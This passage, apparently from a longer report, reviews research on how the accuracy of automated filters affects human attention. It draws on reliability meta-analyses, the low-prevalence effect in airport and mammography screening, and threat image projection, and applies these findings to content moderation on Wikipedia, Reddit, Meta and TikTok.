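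Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score: 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons from experiments that tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line to predict the score from the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, so aids below that level were more likely to hurt than to help. Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as 63% to 77%, and Onnasch and colleagues as 65% to 75%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the scores.

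An aid can do harm only if people keep using it or spend too much effort making up for its errors. Wickens and Colcombe noted that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. One reason is workload, since doing the whole job themselves would take attention away from their other tasks. Onnasch and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which people who distrust a poor alarm check it so often that they neglect everything else.

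Rein and colleagues re-examined the estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' main screens. They dropped seven of the 16 studies they attributed to Wickens and Dixon, mostly because these lacked a suitable comparison with unaided people, and added three others. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations and do not depend on the number of participants. Their 34 comparisons gave the line

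effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%.

That is close to 70%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group, one of which was the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. The interval may also be too narrow, because their method treated the 34 comparisons as independent although many came from the same experiment.

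The comparisons also suggest that the limit depends on having several tasks. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, they did better with the aid, though not always significantly. One of these aids was only 67% reliable. Another was right in only 40% of its alarms, but was 95% reliable overall because it was nearly always right when it stayed silent. For a moderator with no other task, a filter may have to be well below 65% reliable before it is worse than having none.

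How any such figure applies to moderation depends on how one counts the easy cases. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft software passed their threshold comfortably if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, but failed if they counted none of them. Filter X's accuracy likewise falls from 97.6% to 40%, or 1,600 cases out of 3,960, if one excludes the clean posts it correctly leaves alone. Rein and colleagues also tried precision, which would suit verdict review better, but found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped.

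In both analyses, people did better as the aid became more reliable, so neither gives a reason to aim for 70%. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with an alarm that caught only 68.75% of malfunctions still did better on the gauges than students with no alarm. Both analyses fitted straight lines, which cannot show whether performance peaks at some middle level of reliability, so they provide no evidence for such a peak and cannot rule one out.

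### How much of the decision the aid takes over

Two equally accurate aids can leave people with different amounts of work. Researchers divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. A filter that highlights a suspicious phrase helps with analysis, while one that recommends removal also helps choose the action.

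Across 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation, routine performance tended to improve as the degree rose (average rank correlation 0.51), but people tended to lose track of what was going on. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, those who had used more of it tended to do worse (average correlation −0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the experiments where the more automated aid began to choose actions, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although very few of these experiments tested a breakdown.

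These averages come from rankings within small experiments, so they show the direction of an effect on performance but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical and see a frustrating gap between such models' predictions and real life. The breakdowns were also total, so the results apply better to a moderator whose filter goes offline than to one who sees an occasional wrong flag. Still, the results suggest that a platform could keep moderators' skills up by showing them the evidence without a recommended verdict.

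### Two ways to make a filter worse

"Partly accurate" filters can make very different kinds of errors, so a platform that wanted a less accurate filter would have to choose which kind to add. The table shows the effect of adding either 300 false flags or 300 misses to Filter Y's work on 100,000 posts.

| | Filter Y | With 300 more false flags | With 300 more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
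| Wrong flags among all flags | 1 in 21 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 18 |
| Missed violations among unflagged posts | 1 in 4,896 | 1 in 4,881 | 1 in 307 |

In verdict review, the extra misses would leave 300 more violations on the platform and give moderators hardly any more reason to examine flags. The extra false flags would give them more reason, and moderators could correct those errors. But a moderator who catches 30% of Filter Y's wrong flags would have to catch 83% of the over-flagging version's wrong flags, or more innocent posts would stay removed than before. Whether she would read that carefully or start dismissing flags probably depends on how hard the posts are to check and how much time she has.

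The extra false flags would change almost nothing for an auditor who reviews unflagged posts. If she spends half a minute on each post, the extra misses would let her find a violation about every two and a half hours instead of once a week. That might keep her more alert, but she reads only a sample, so most of the added violations would stay up.

People who learn to watch for one kind of error in an aid do not necessarily watch for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses later checked more carefully when the aid was silent and overlooked fewer problems, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.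 Because the misses occurred in training, the experiment also suggests that a platform could teach moderators to check what a filter leaves unflagged without adding errors to the live filter.

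## Rare targets and planted test items in airport and medical screening, from 2005

In the experiments with gauges and alarms, people missed failures partly because they left the monitoring to a machine. Even without a machine to rely on, people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A good filter can cause it even in a moderator who doesn't know the filter exists, because the filter removes most violations before she sees the queue.

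Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the effect in 2005 by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures. The pictures imitated the overlapping, ambiguous shapes in medical X-rays and luggage scans (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. The image in a screening task stays in view until the person decides, unlike the double steps in Mackworth's clock test.

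Professionals show the effect too. In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags held one than when at most one in 20 did. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular caseload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

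Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. That estimate may be too high, because the radiologists knew that the later session was a test. In a laboratory search task, people found more targets, both rare and common, while being filmed, so part of the radiologists' improvement may have come from being observed.

Laboratory experiments can rarely test targets that appear in less than 1% of images, because volunteers would have to look at thousands of images to see a handful of targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from millions of trials of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rays of luggage. Of the game's 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological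 Science, reports that players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this relationship explained about 92% of the variation between items. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, which is difficult to rule out using game data.

The game shows that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears. A player who often found guns could still miss an item she had rarely seen. A moderator's queue may likewise contain plenty of spam and insults but very few posts that recruit for a violent group. The overall share of violations would then be a poor guide to her chance of catching the recruitment posts.

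### A stricter standard or a shorter search

In a 2007 follow-up to the first study, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, with no loss of sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, tested this on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, mostly between 2% and 5%, with one near 50%. At low prevalence, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably, with a difference of 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Small studies reported the largest criterion shifts, which suggests that selective publication has inflated the average, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. The direction of the shift is still hardly in doubt,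 and its size did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

Becoming stricter can be sensible. Take a hypothetical reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, signal detection theory puts her best criterion at

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′,

where p is the prevalence and the criterion is a number of standard deviations above the average innocent post. At 50% prevalence the second term is zero, and she misses 7% of violations and wrongly reports 7% of innocent posts. Now give her 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. If she keeps the same criterion, she makes 668 errors, of which 661 are false alarms. With the best criterion for 1% prevalence she makes only 63, but 51 of them are misses, so more than half of the violations stay up. If the platform considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it will want her to use a criterion that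 misses about 17. The shift does damage in screening because a missed bomb or tumour is far worse than an unnecessary search or a second scan.

The criterion explains only part of the effect of rarity, as Wolfe acknowledges. People also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image and answered "absent" faster as targets became rarer. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that in some tasks people grow so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too soon. Making people answer more slowly should prevent these hasty responses, but when Wolfe and colleagues did so in 2007, the effect of rarity remained.

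Feedback makes the criterion shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation greater in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right than in experiments without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. Moderators seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies that give it constantly may overstate how much rarity affects them.

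Without feedback, people may err in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that when people sort items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they widen it to include items they would earlier have left out. Much moderation is more like this task than like looking for a gun. A moderator deciding whether a short comment is harassment can see the whole comment and must judge where the line falls. If a filter has removed the worst abuse, she may start to treat rudeness as harassment. Finding a violation buried in a long video is a search task, and there she is more likely to miss it. According to Caruso and colleagues, withholding feedback in search tasks tends to weaken or remove the strict bias but does not reliably produce a lenient one.

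### How a filter makes violations rare

About 0.4% of the posts that Filter X leaves unflagged break the rules. That is close to the rate of cancer in North American breast screening, which Wolfe puts at three or four per thousand women. For Filter Y, the figure is about 0.02%, well within the range where the game's players missed most items. Violations are this rare among the unflagged posts an auditor reviews, whether or not she trusts the filter.

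The prevalence effect is distinct from complacency. A platform may reduce complacency by hiding the filter's verdict for part of the day, but this does not change prevalence, because the mix of posts in the queue stays the same.

In verdict review, a better filter has the opposite effect on moderators, because violations make up a larger share of its flags. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert found in 2010 that when targets were very common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. For a moderator who checks flags, a false alarm means confirming the removal of an innocent post. A better filter could therefore make auditors too reluctant to report violations and verdict reviewers too ready to see them. Selective automation can avoid both problems, because the share of violations in the queue can stay the same as the filter improves.

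Replacing Filter Y with the worse Filter X would be a poor solution to the auditor's problem. It would let through 380 more violations, and violations would still be about as rare in her queue as cancers are in breast screening.

### Remedies that failed, and bursts that worked

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers in the 2007 study tried several remedies besides slower answers: having two people search together, mixing common targets in with the rare ones, using several categories with different prevalence, and showing images with more than one target. None improved the detection of rare targets. Later researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, and that failed too. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the effect.

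Changing the question searchers answer works better, at least in the laboratory. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which people picked the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect shrank substantially. But in baggage screening, this method would flag an item in every bag, including those with no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

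Motivation also affects how often people miss rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduces this low prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports a reduction without relying on payment alone. False feedback means telling people they missed targets that were never there, so that they believe targets are more common. A platform that did this to its moderators would be deceiving them about the quality of their work.

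The only remedy that worked in 2007 was a short burst of images in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. When people returned to images with rare targets and no feedback, they found more of the targets. In a similar test in 2013, airport screeners searched three blocks of bags with few threats and no feedback, one block in which half of the bags held a threat and every answer got feedback, and then a last block with few threats. They did better in the last block than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat.

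Feedback helps here because people receive it during a burst, when it leads them to believe that targets are common, and nothing in the period that follows corrects this impression. But people who expect more targets also tend to see more that are not there, and in the 2007 study the bursts increased false alarms. An airport may accept a few more bag searches to detect one more weapon, but a moderation team would have to decide how many innocent posts it was willing to remove for each additional violation found.

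### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports had meanwhile been adding fictional targets to live screening with a system called threat image projection. The system merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If she lets a bag with a fictional threat through, the system shows her the image she missed. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

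The system also records each screener's hit rate on fictional threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test before returning to work.

Direct evidence that the system improves the detection of real threats is scarce, partly because the United States treats the performance data as sensitive security information. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the system's introduction, which found that detection rose at airports that had adopted it compared with those that had not. Screeners also said that it made the job more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways that affected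 detection, such as training or staffing.

Planted threats do not stop attention from falling over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of live checkpoints that used the system's records. When workload was high, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on, even though planted threats kept appearing. The airport could see this decline in the records, but would otherwise have noticed it only if a real weapon got through.

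The score is meaningful only if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one airport, where screeners had caught 88% of the fictional threats. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view, where no attacker would put them. These problems affected 65% of images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a threat projected onto a bag. The raters had just spent an hour learning about such flaws, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14%.

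A screener who learns to spot the flaws can earn a high score without becoming any better at finding weapons. Repetition may have the same effect. At that airport each fictional threat appeared about 376 times a year on average, often enough for experienced staff to remember some of them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats that represent the real ones, and judging individuals only on pooled data. Over 30 planted items, someone who truly catches 88% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so she could score below 80% in a month by chance. Over 300 items, the standard error falls to about two points.

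### What planted targets change

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve the detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. They then searched a second block of 250 regular displays, plus 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in a burst halfway through the block, and half of these contained a T. The other students saw them scattered through the block, and all of them contained a T. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the regular displays, with no significant difference between them. The false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%.

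The next experiment had two targets, T and O, and varied how many of the planted displays contained each. The table shows how much adding planted displays improved the hit rate for a target, in standard deviations of the students' individual improvements.

| Share of planted displays that contained the target | Improvement in finding it |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
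| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Planting one letter did not improve detection of the other. An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. With or without planting, students inspected about 17 of 24 items before deciding that a display had no target. But with planting, they looked first at items that resembled the letter they had met most often in the planted displays. Their hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, largely because they were more likely to look at the target.

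In the last experiment, planted targets helped even when students received no feedback and could not tell them from the rest. Across the groups with and without feedback, the hit rate for the letter planted most often rose from 71% to 79%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making people expect the target more often. Students who received feedback did better overall, but their lead did not differ significantly between blocks with and without planting, so chance differences between the groups may explain some of it. Feedback is still useful in practice, since a person who misses a planted target and isn't told has no reason to think targets are common.

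These results come from students looking for plain letters. The first experiment had one planted display for every five others and the second had one for every three, while airports plant far fewer. False alarm rates were so low that the experiments could not show whether planting makes people better at telling targets from non-targets or only more willing to report targets. False alarms seem likely to be more common in content moderation than in these experiments, because an innocent joke can closely resemble a threat.

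The medical evidence for planting test cases is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The comparison was with another safeguard, not a single unassisted reader, and hospitals that already pay for two readers may gain little from planting. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the influences on the prevalence effect, so results from people reading unmarked images may not apply to people who see software's marks on suspicious areas.

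### Planting in a moderator's queue

A platform can raise the prevalence of targets that moderators see without making its filter worse. In verdict review, it would attach false flags to posts it already knows are innocent and mix them with the filter's own flags. If the platform adds about 300 of these to Filter Y's flags, the share of wrong flags rises from one in 21 to one in six, just as if the filter had wrongly flagged 300 more posts. At half a minute each, the extra flags take the moderator two and a half hours in either case. But the planted posts are copies, so no user loses a post when the moderator gets one wrong.

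For an auditor, the platform would plant known violations among unflagged posts. Planting about four per thousand would match the prevalence behind Filter X. To make one post in 20 a violation, the platform would have to add about 53 to every thousand, and reading them would add about 26 minutes to more than eight hours of work. The auditor may also slow down on the ordinary posts. In the three experiments where planting slowed Becker's students, they took 5% to 8% longer to decide that a display held no target. Planting real violations also shows moderators more disturbing material than the job requires.

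Planted wrong flags could also make a moderator distrust the filter. If she concludes that one flag in six is wrong, she may start to overturn correct ones, which would put violations back on the platform. Telling her immediately that a flag was a test should limit this, because she can then separate the tests from the filter's own mistakes. But she would also learn that real mistakes are rare, and she may begin to look for signs of a test instead of reading the post. Bonuses for catching planted errors would give her more reason to do so.

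Copies of real posts have an advantage over projected weapons because the platform does not have to merge two images. Moderators can still recognize the copies as planted from an old date, a dead link or a joke about last year's news. Many platforms already keep posts with agreed answers for quality checks and could plant these, but a moderator who has seen a post before may remember the answer.

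The choice of planted posts matters most. If planted Ts do not help people find Os, planted racial slurs may not help moderators find investment scams. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from one broad category, such as weapons, could help people find the whole category. To be useful to an auditor, planted posts should resemble what the filter currently misses. A platform can draw them from successful appeals, user reports and earlier audits, but it cannot plant a new kind of violation until someone has found examples by other means.

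## What platforms and communities have recorded, 2013 to 2026

Evidence from content moderation itself is thinner than evidence from laboratories, airports and hospitals. The best of it comes from Wikipedia, which publishes a record of every edit, including who undid it and how soon.

### When Wikipedia's vandalism bot stopped

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles and revert, or undo, other people's edits. A program called ClueBot NG also reverts edits that look like vandalism, without human approval. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when its threshold limits false positives to 0.1%, and it caught about 55% under an older limit of 0.25%. If 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter setting spares up to 143 good edits and leaves people 750 more bad ones to find. Protecting innocent editors is a good reason to accept those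 extra misses, and it is unrelated to keeping reviewers alert.

In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that the time between an edit and its reversal almost doubled while the bot was down. People and other programs at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during an outage, but eventually caught up. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) credits the recovery to the variety of Wikipedia's defences, which include other bots, people using fast reviewing tools or an ordinary browser, and scripts that process edits in batches.

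The delay could have almost doubled even if every editor had carried on exactly as before, so it isn't clear evidence that editors had grown complacent because the bot was good. Suppose people take ten minutes on average to revert vandalism and the bot does it instantly. If the bot normally makes 40% of the reverts, the overall average is six minutes, and it rises by two thirds, to ten minutes, when the bot stops. If the bot normally makes 55%, the average more than doubles, from four and a half minutes to ten. Editors may even have worked harder while the bot was down, since they had more vandalism to deal with.

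The outages also compare a working bot with no bot. They cannot show how editors would respond to one that was merely less accurate.

### What a coloured dot does

Wikipedia editors can turn on a tool called RCFilters, which puts coloured dots beside recent edits. A machine-learning system called ORES estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each edit is damaging, and RCFilters adds a dot if that score passes a threshold. Orange and red dots appear by default, but editors have to switch on the yellow ones.

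Edits that score just above and just below a threshold are almost the same, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should be the effect of the dot. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) used this comparison to study 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They kept only non-bot edits within 0.03 of a threshold and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

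| Dot | Label | Share reverted just below the threshold | Share reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| Orange | Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Red | Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

The red figures are the least trustworthy, because on some language editions bots automatically revert edits at that level.

Edits on either side of the yellow threshold were about equally bad, yet editors reverted three times as many of those with a dot. Either the dots led them to revert good edits, or they overlooked bad edits that had no dot. To check for the first problem, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted the reverts that a third editor later undid. Among reverts of unregistered users' edits, the share undone fell slightly at the orange threshold (from 3.1% to 2.8%) and the red one (from 3.3% to 2.9%), with no clear change at the yellow one. The dots therefore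 don't seem to have caused many bad reverts, although a third editor who sees the dot may be inclined to trust it too.

If all the extra reverts were deserved, editors were missing about two thirds of the damage just below the yellow threshold that they would have removed if it had been marked with a dot. Just below the orange threshold, they were missing nearly half. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, since people didn't act when the aid gave no alert. Relying on the dots may have been a sensible use of their time, because volunteers can't read everything and the dots marked the edits most likely to be damaging.

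The dots also partly replaced registration status as a shortcut for judging edits. Just below the orange threshold, editors reverted 33.5% of edits by unregistered users and 15.5% of those by registered ones. Just above it, they reverted 50.2% and 44.5%. A flag can evidently make people look at edits they would otherwise have trusted because of who wrote them. The same did not happen with profile pages. Among registered users, the yellow dot raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, usually newcomers, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

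### Volunteers and AutoModerator

Volunteers run Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and do much of the moderation. Many of them use AutoModerator, a program that follows rules the volunteers write, such as removing every comment that contains a certain word. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied AutoModerator in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators.

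According to a summary of interviews in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), Reddit's Automoderator made moderation more efficient, but it also changed the work and could add unnecessary tasks. Moderators needed better tools for auditing how well their rules performed. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) adds that the program may protect moderators' mental health, but people still have to correct its mistakes. For instance, a rule against a slur also removes a comment that quotes the slur to complain about it. Unless the commenter objects, a moderator will find the mistake only by reading the removed comments.

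*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* found that volunteer moderators across 156 subreddits carried out 20.2% more corrective actions and 14.9% more supportive ones when bots took over some of the moderation. This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that people do less when a machine takes over. But moderators can take more actions while giving each one less thought. Communities may also adopt bots as they grow busier, and the extra activity would itself raise the number of actions unless the analysis fully accounted for it.

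Lai and colleagues mention a case more directly relevant to worse filters, in which they let a version of their own model report comments to a subreddit's moderators. The model flagged so many harmless comments that the moderators asked the researchers to shut it down. This is only an anecdote, with no measurements of attention. Paid moderators usually can't switch off a bad filter, so they might start to dismiss its flags instead.

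### Deciding in advance when to trust a model

Under conditional delegation, Lai and colleagues' main proposal, people judge the model before it goes live. They write a list of keywords, and the model's "toxic" label then counts only for comments that contain one of them. The keyword "you" worked well on Wikipedia because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary replies. A filter that reported every comment containing "you" would have reported a huge number of harmless ones.

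To test the idea, the researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon's crowdwork site and kept 234 after a basic check. Half worked with Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments. The model did much worse on the Reddit comments, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 on Wikipedia.

In each half, one group wrote keyword rules without help from the model. A second group could see how the model classified each comment they looked up. A third also saw which words had led to that classification, and a fourth also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. Everyone had to write at least ten rules. They earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, up to a maximum bonus of two dollars.

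The rules made the model more precise on both the Wikipedia and Reddit comments. The model with rules also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. For the Reddit comments, people who saw a list of the model's top words wrote a significantly less precise set of rules than people who had no model. The list seems to have led some of them to choose swear words that were also common in harmless comments. It helped people write rules faster, but they apparently checked the suggestions less carefully than they should have.

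Lai and colleagues also measured engagement by the number of searches and other actions, the number of rules, and the time people spent. People who saw the model's verdicts took more actions than people who wrote plain keyword rules. But the researchers found no significant difference between the Wikipedia and Reddit groups on any of these measures, even though the model was much less accurate on Reddit. So the experiment gives no sign that people worked harder when the model was less accurate. This evidence is weak, because the comments also differed between the groups, nobody told participants how accurate the model was, and writing rules is a different job from reviewing posts.

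Conditional delegation replaces constant monitoring with a period of careful work at the start. Some monitoring is still necessary because slang changes, and a rule that worked last year may fail this year. The moderators in Jhaver and colleagues' study wanted auditing tools for much the same reason.

### Reviewer time as the scarce resource

Lykouris and Weng treat moderation as a queueing problem. More posts need a human decision than moderators can review, so the platform has to choose which ones to queue for them.

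In their model, the AI sees only a post's type, meaning a set of features such as its wording. Each post also has a true cost c for every hour it stays up, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is harmless. The AI can learn how costs are distributed within a type, but only a human review reveals the cost of a particular post. Without a review, the AI treats all posts of a type alike and chooses the action with the smaller expected loss. The hourly loss is then

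r = min(E[max(c, 0)], E[max(−c, 0)]),

where the first term is the expected harm from leaving the post up and the second is the expected value lost by taking it down. If people would view the post for ℓ hours, a mistake costs r × ℓ on average. The platform sends the post to a reviewer if

w × r × ℓ > Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and w is a weight that the platform sets.

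Two invented types of post show how Lykouris and Weng's rule differs from the usual pair of thresholds. In the first type, 30% of posts have a cost of 3 and the rest have a cost of −1. Leaving these posts up loses 0.9 an hour on average and removing them loses 0.7, so the AI removes them. In the second type, half of the posts have a cost of 0.1 and half have a cost of −0.1, so either action loses 0.05. A system that uses only average cost prioritizes the second type, because its average is exactly zero and the AI seems least certain about it, even though mistakes on those posts hardly matter. If people view each post for ten hours and w is 1, Lykouris and Weng's rule sends posts of the first type to review as long as fewer than seven are waiting, and posts of the second type only when none is waiting.

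Lykouris and Weng compare policies with a benchmark that has the same limited number of reviewers. If a platform relies on AI alone or on people alone, its average loss above the benchmark's grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, this excess loss grows only with the square root of that time.

The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so a more accurate filter can only help, by freeing their time for other posts. A model that included attention would have to make the reviewer's chance of discovering c depend on her effort. Her effort might fall when she expects the filter to be right, as in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, or when the queue is long.

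The two kinds of model predict different outcomes on a busy day. In the congestion model, if twice as many posts need review as the team can handle, half of them wait. A real team with a quota might instead give every post half the usual time. The platform would see no backlog and might conclude that it had enough reviewers.

Careless reviews would also harm the filter. Lykouris and Weng point out that reviewers' decisions become the AI's training data, and a second version of their rule sends some posts to people mainly to obtain these labels. If a moderator approves wrong flags without reading them, the filter will learn to repeat its mistakes.

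### Thirty seconds a post and a 95% target

The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. The contractor had to meet a 95% accuracy target, and it measured accuracy by having a second person check a sample of decisions.

Such a target becomes a poor measure of attentiveness when the filter is very accurate. A moderator who approves all of Filter Y's flags without reading them is right 95% of the time and meets the target. If she did the same with Filter X, she would score 45% and her manager would soon notice. A careful moderator who catches all of Filter Y's wrong flags but mistakenly clears 6% of the correct ones would score 94% and miss the target.

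Platforms could avoid this by scoring moderators' decisions on wrong flags separately from their decisions on correct ones. But a sample of 50 decisions on Filter Y's flags would contain only two or three wrong flags, too few to judge a moderator by. Platforms could add more by planting items, as airports do with fictional weapons. The person who checks the sample may also be inattentive.

Disturbing material may discourage moderators from paying close attention. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. A moderator who has seen many violent videos has good reason to turn off the sound or decide from the first frame. She will make some mistakes as a result, but a manager who looks only at her speed may think she is doing well. A filter that removes the worst material without review spares moderators from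 seeing some of it. Deliberately weakening the filter would expose them to more, a harm that does not arise in experiments where people monitor gauges or letters.

### Fewer moderators and more AI

Large platforms are trying to improve their filters. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and give more of the work to AI, including repetitive reviews of graphic content. People would still handle appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught.

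heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of 2026. The company's internal tests found that the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the models blocked harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure their performance, which the company denies.

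With a 13% reduction, the models still make 87 errors for every 100 that human reviewers make. Unless those reviewers were almost perfect, a moderator checking the models' work would find plenty of errors to correct, so she should not lose attention because errors are rare. The comparison also depends on the conditions the reviewers worked under. If they had half a minute for each post, some of the models' advantage may come from the reviewers' haste.

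Job cuts have accompanied these changes. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta with moderators. In Barcelona, the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, alleging retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. Burne's *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (2026) reports that a former trainer for Meta told the Irish Examiner that human reviewers remain essential.

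TikTok employs around 2,000 people in Ireland, according to Meath Chronicle's *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the company is cutting jobs in Dublin, with a net loss of about 300 after it creates 320 new posts. Those figures cover all kinds of staff. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes the Irish and Spanish cuts as part of a wider dismantling of moderation teams in Europe, as platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

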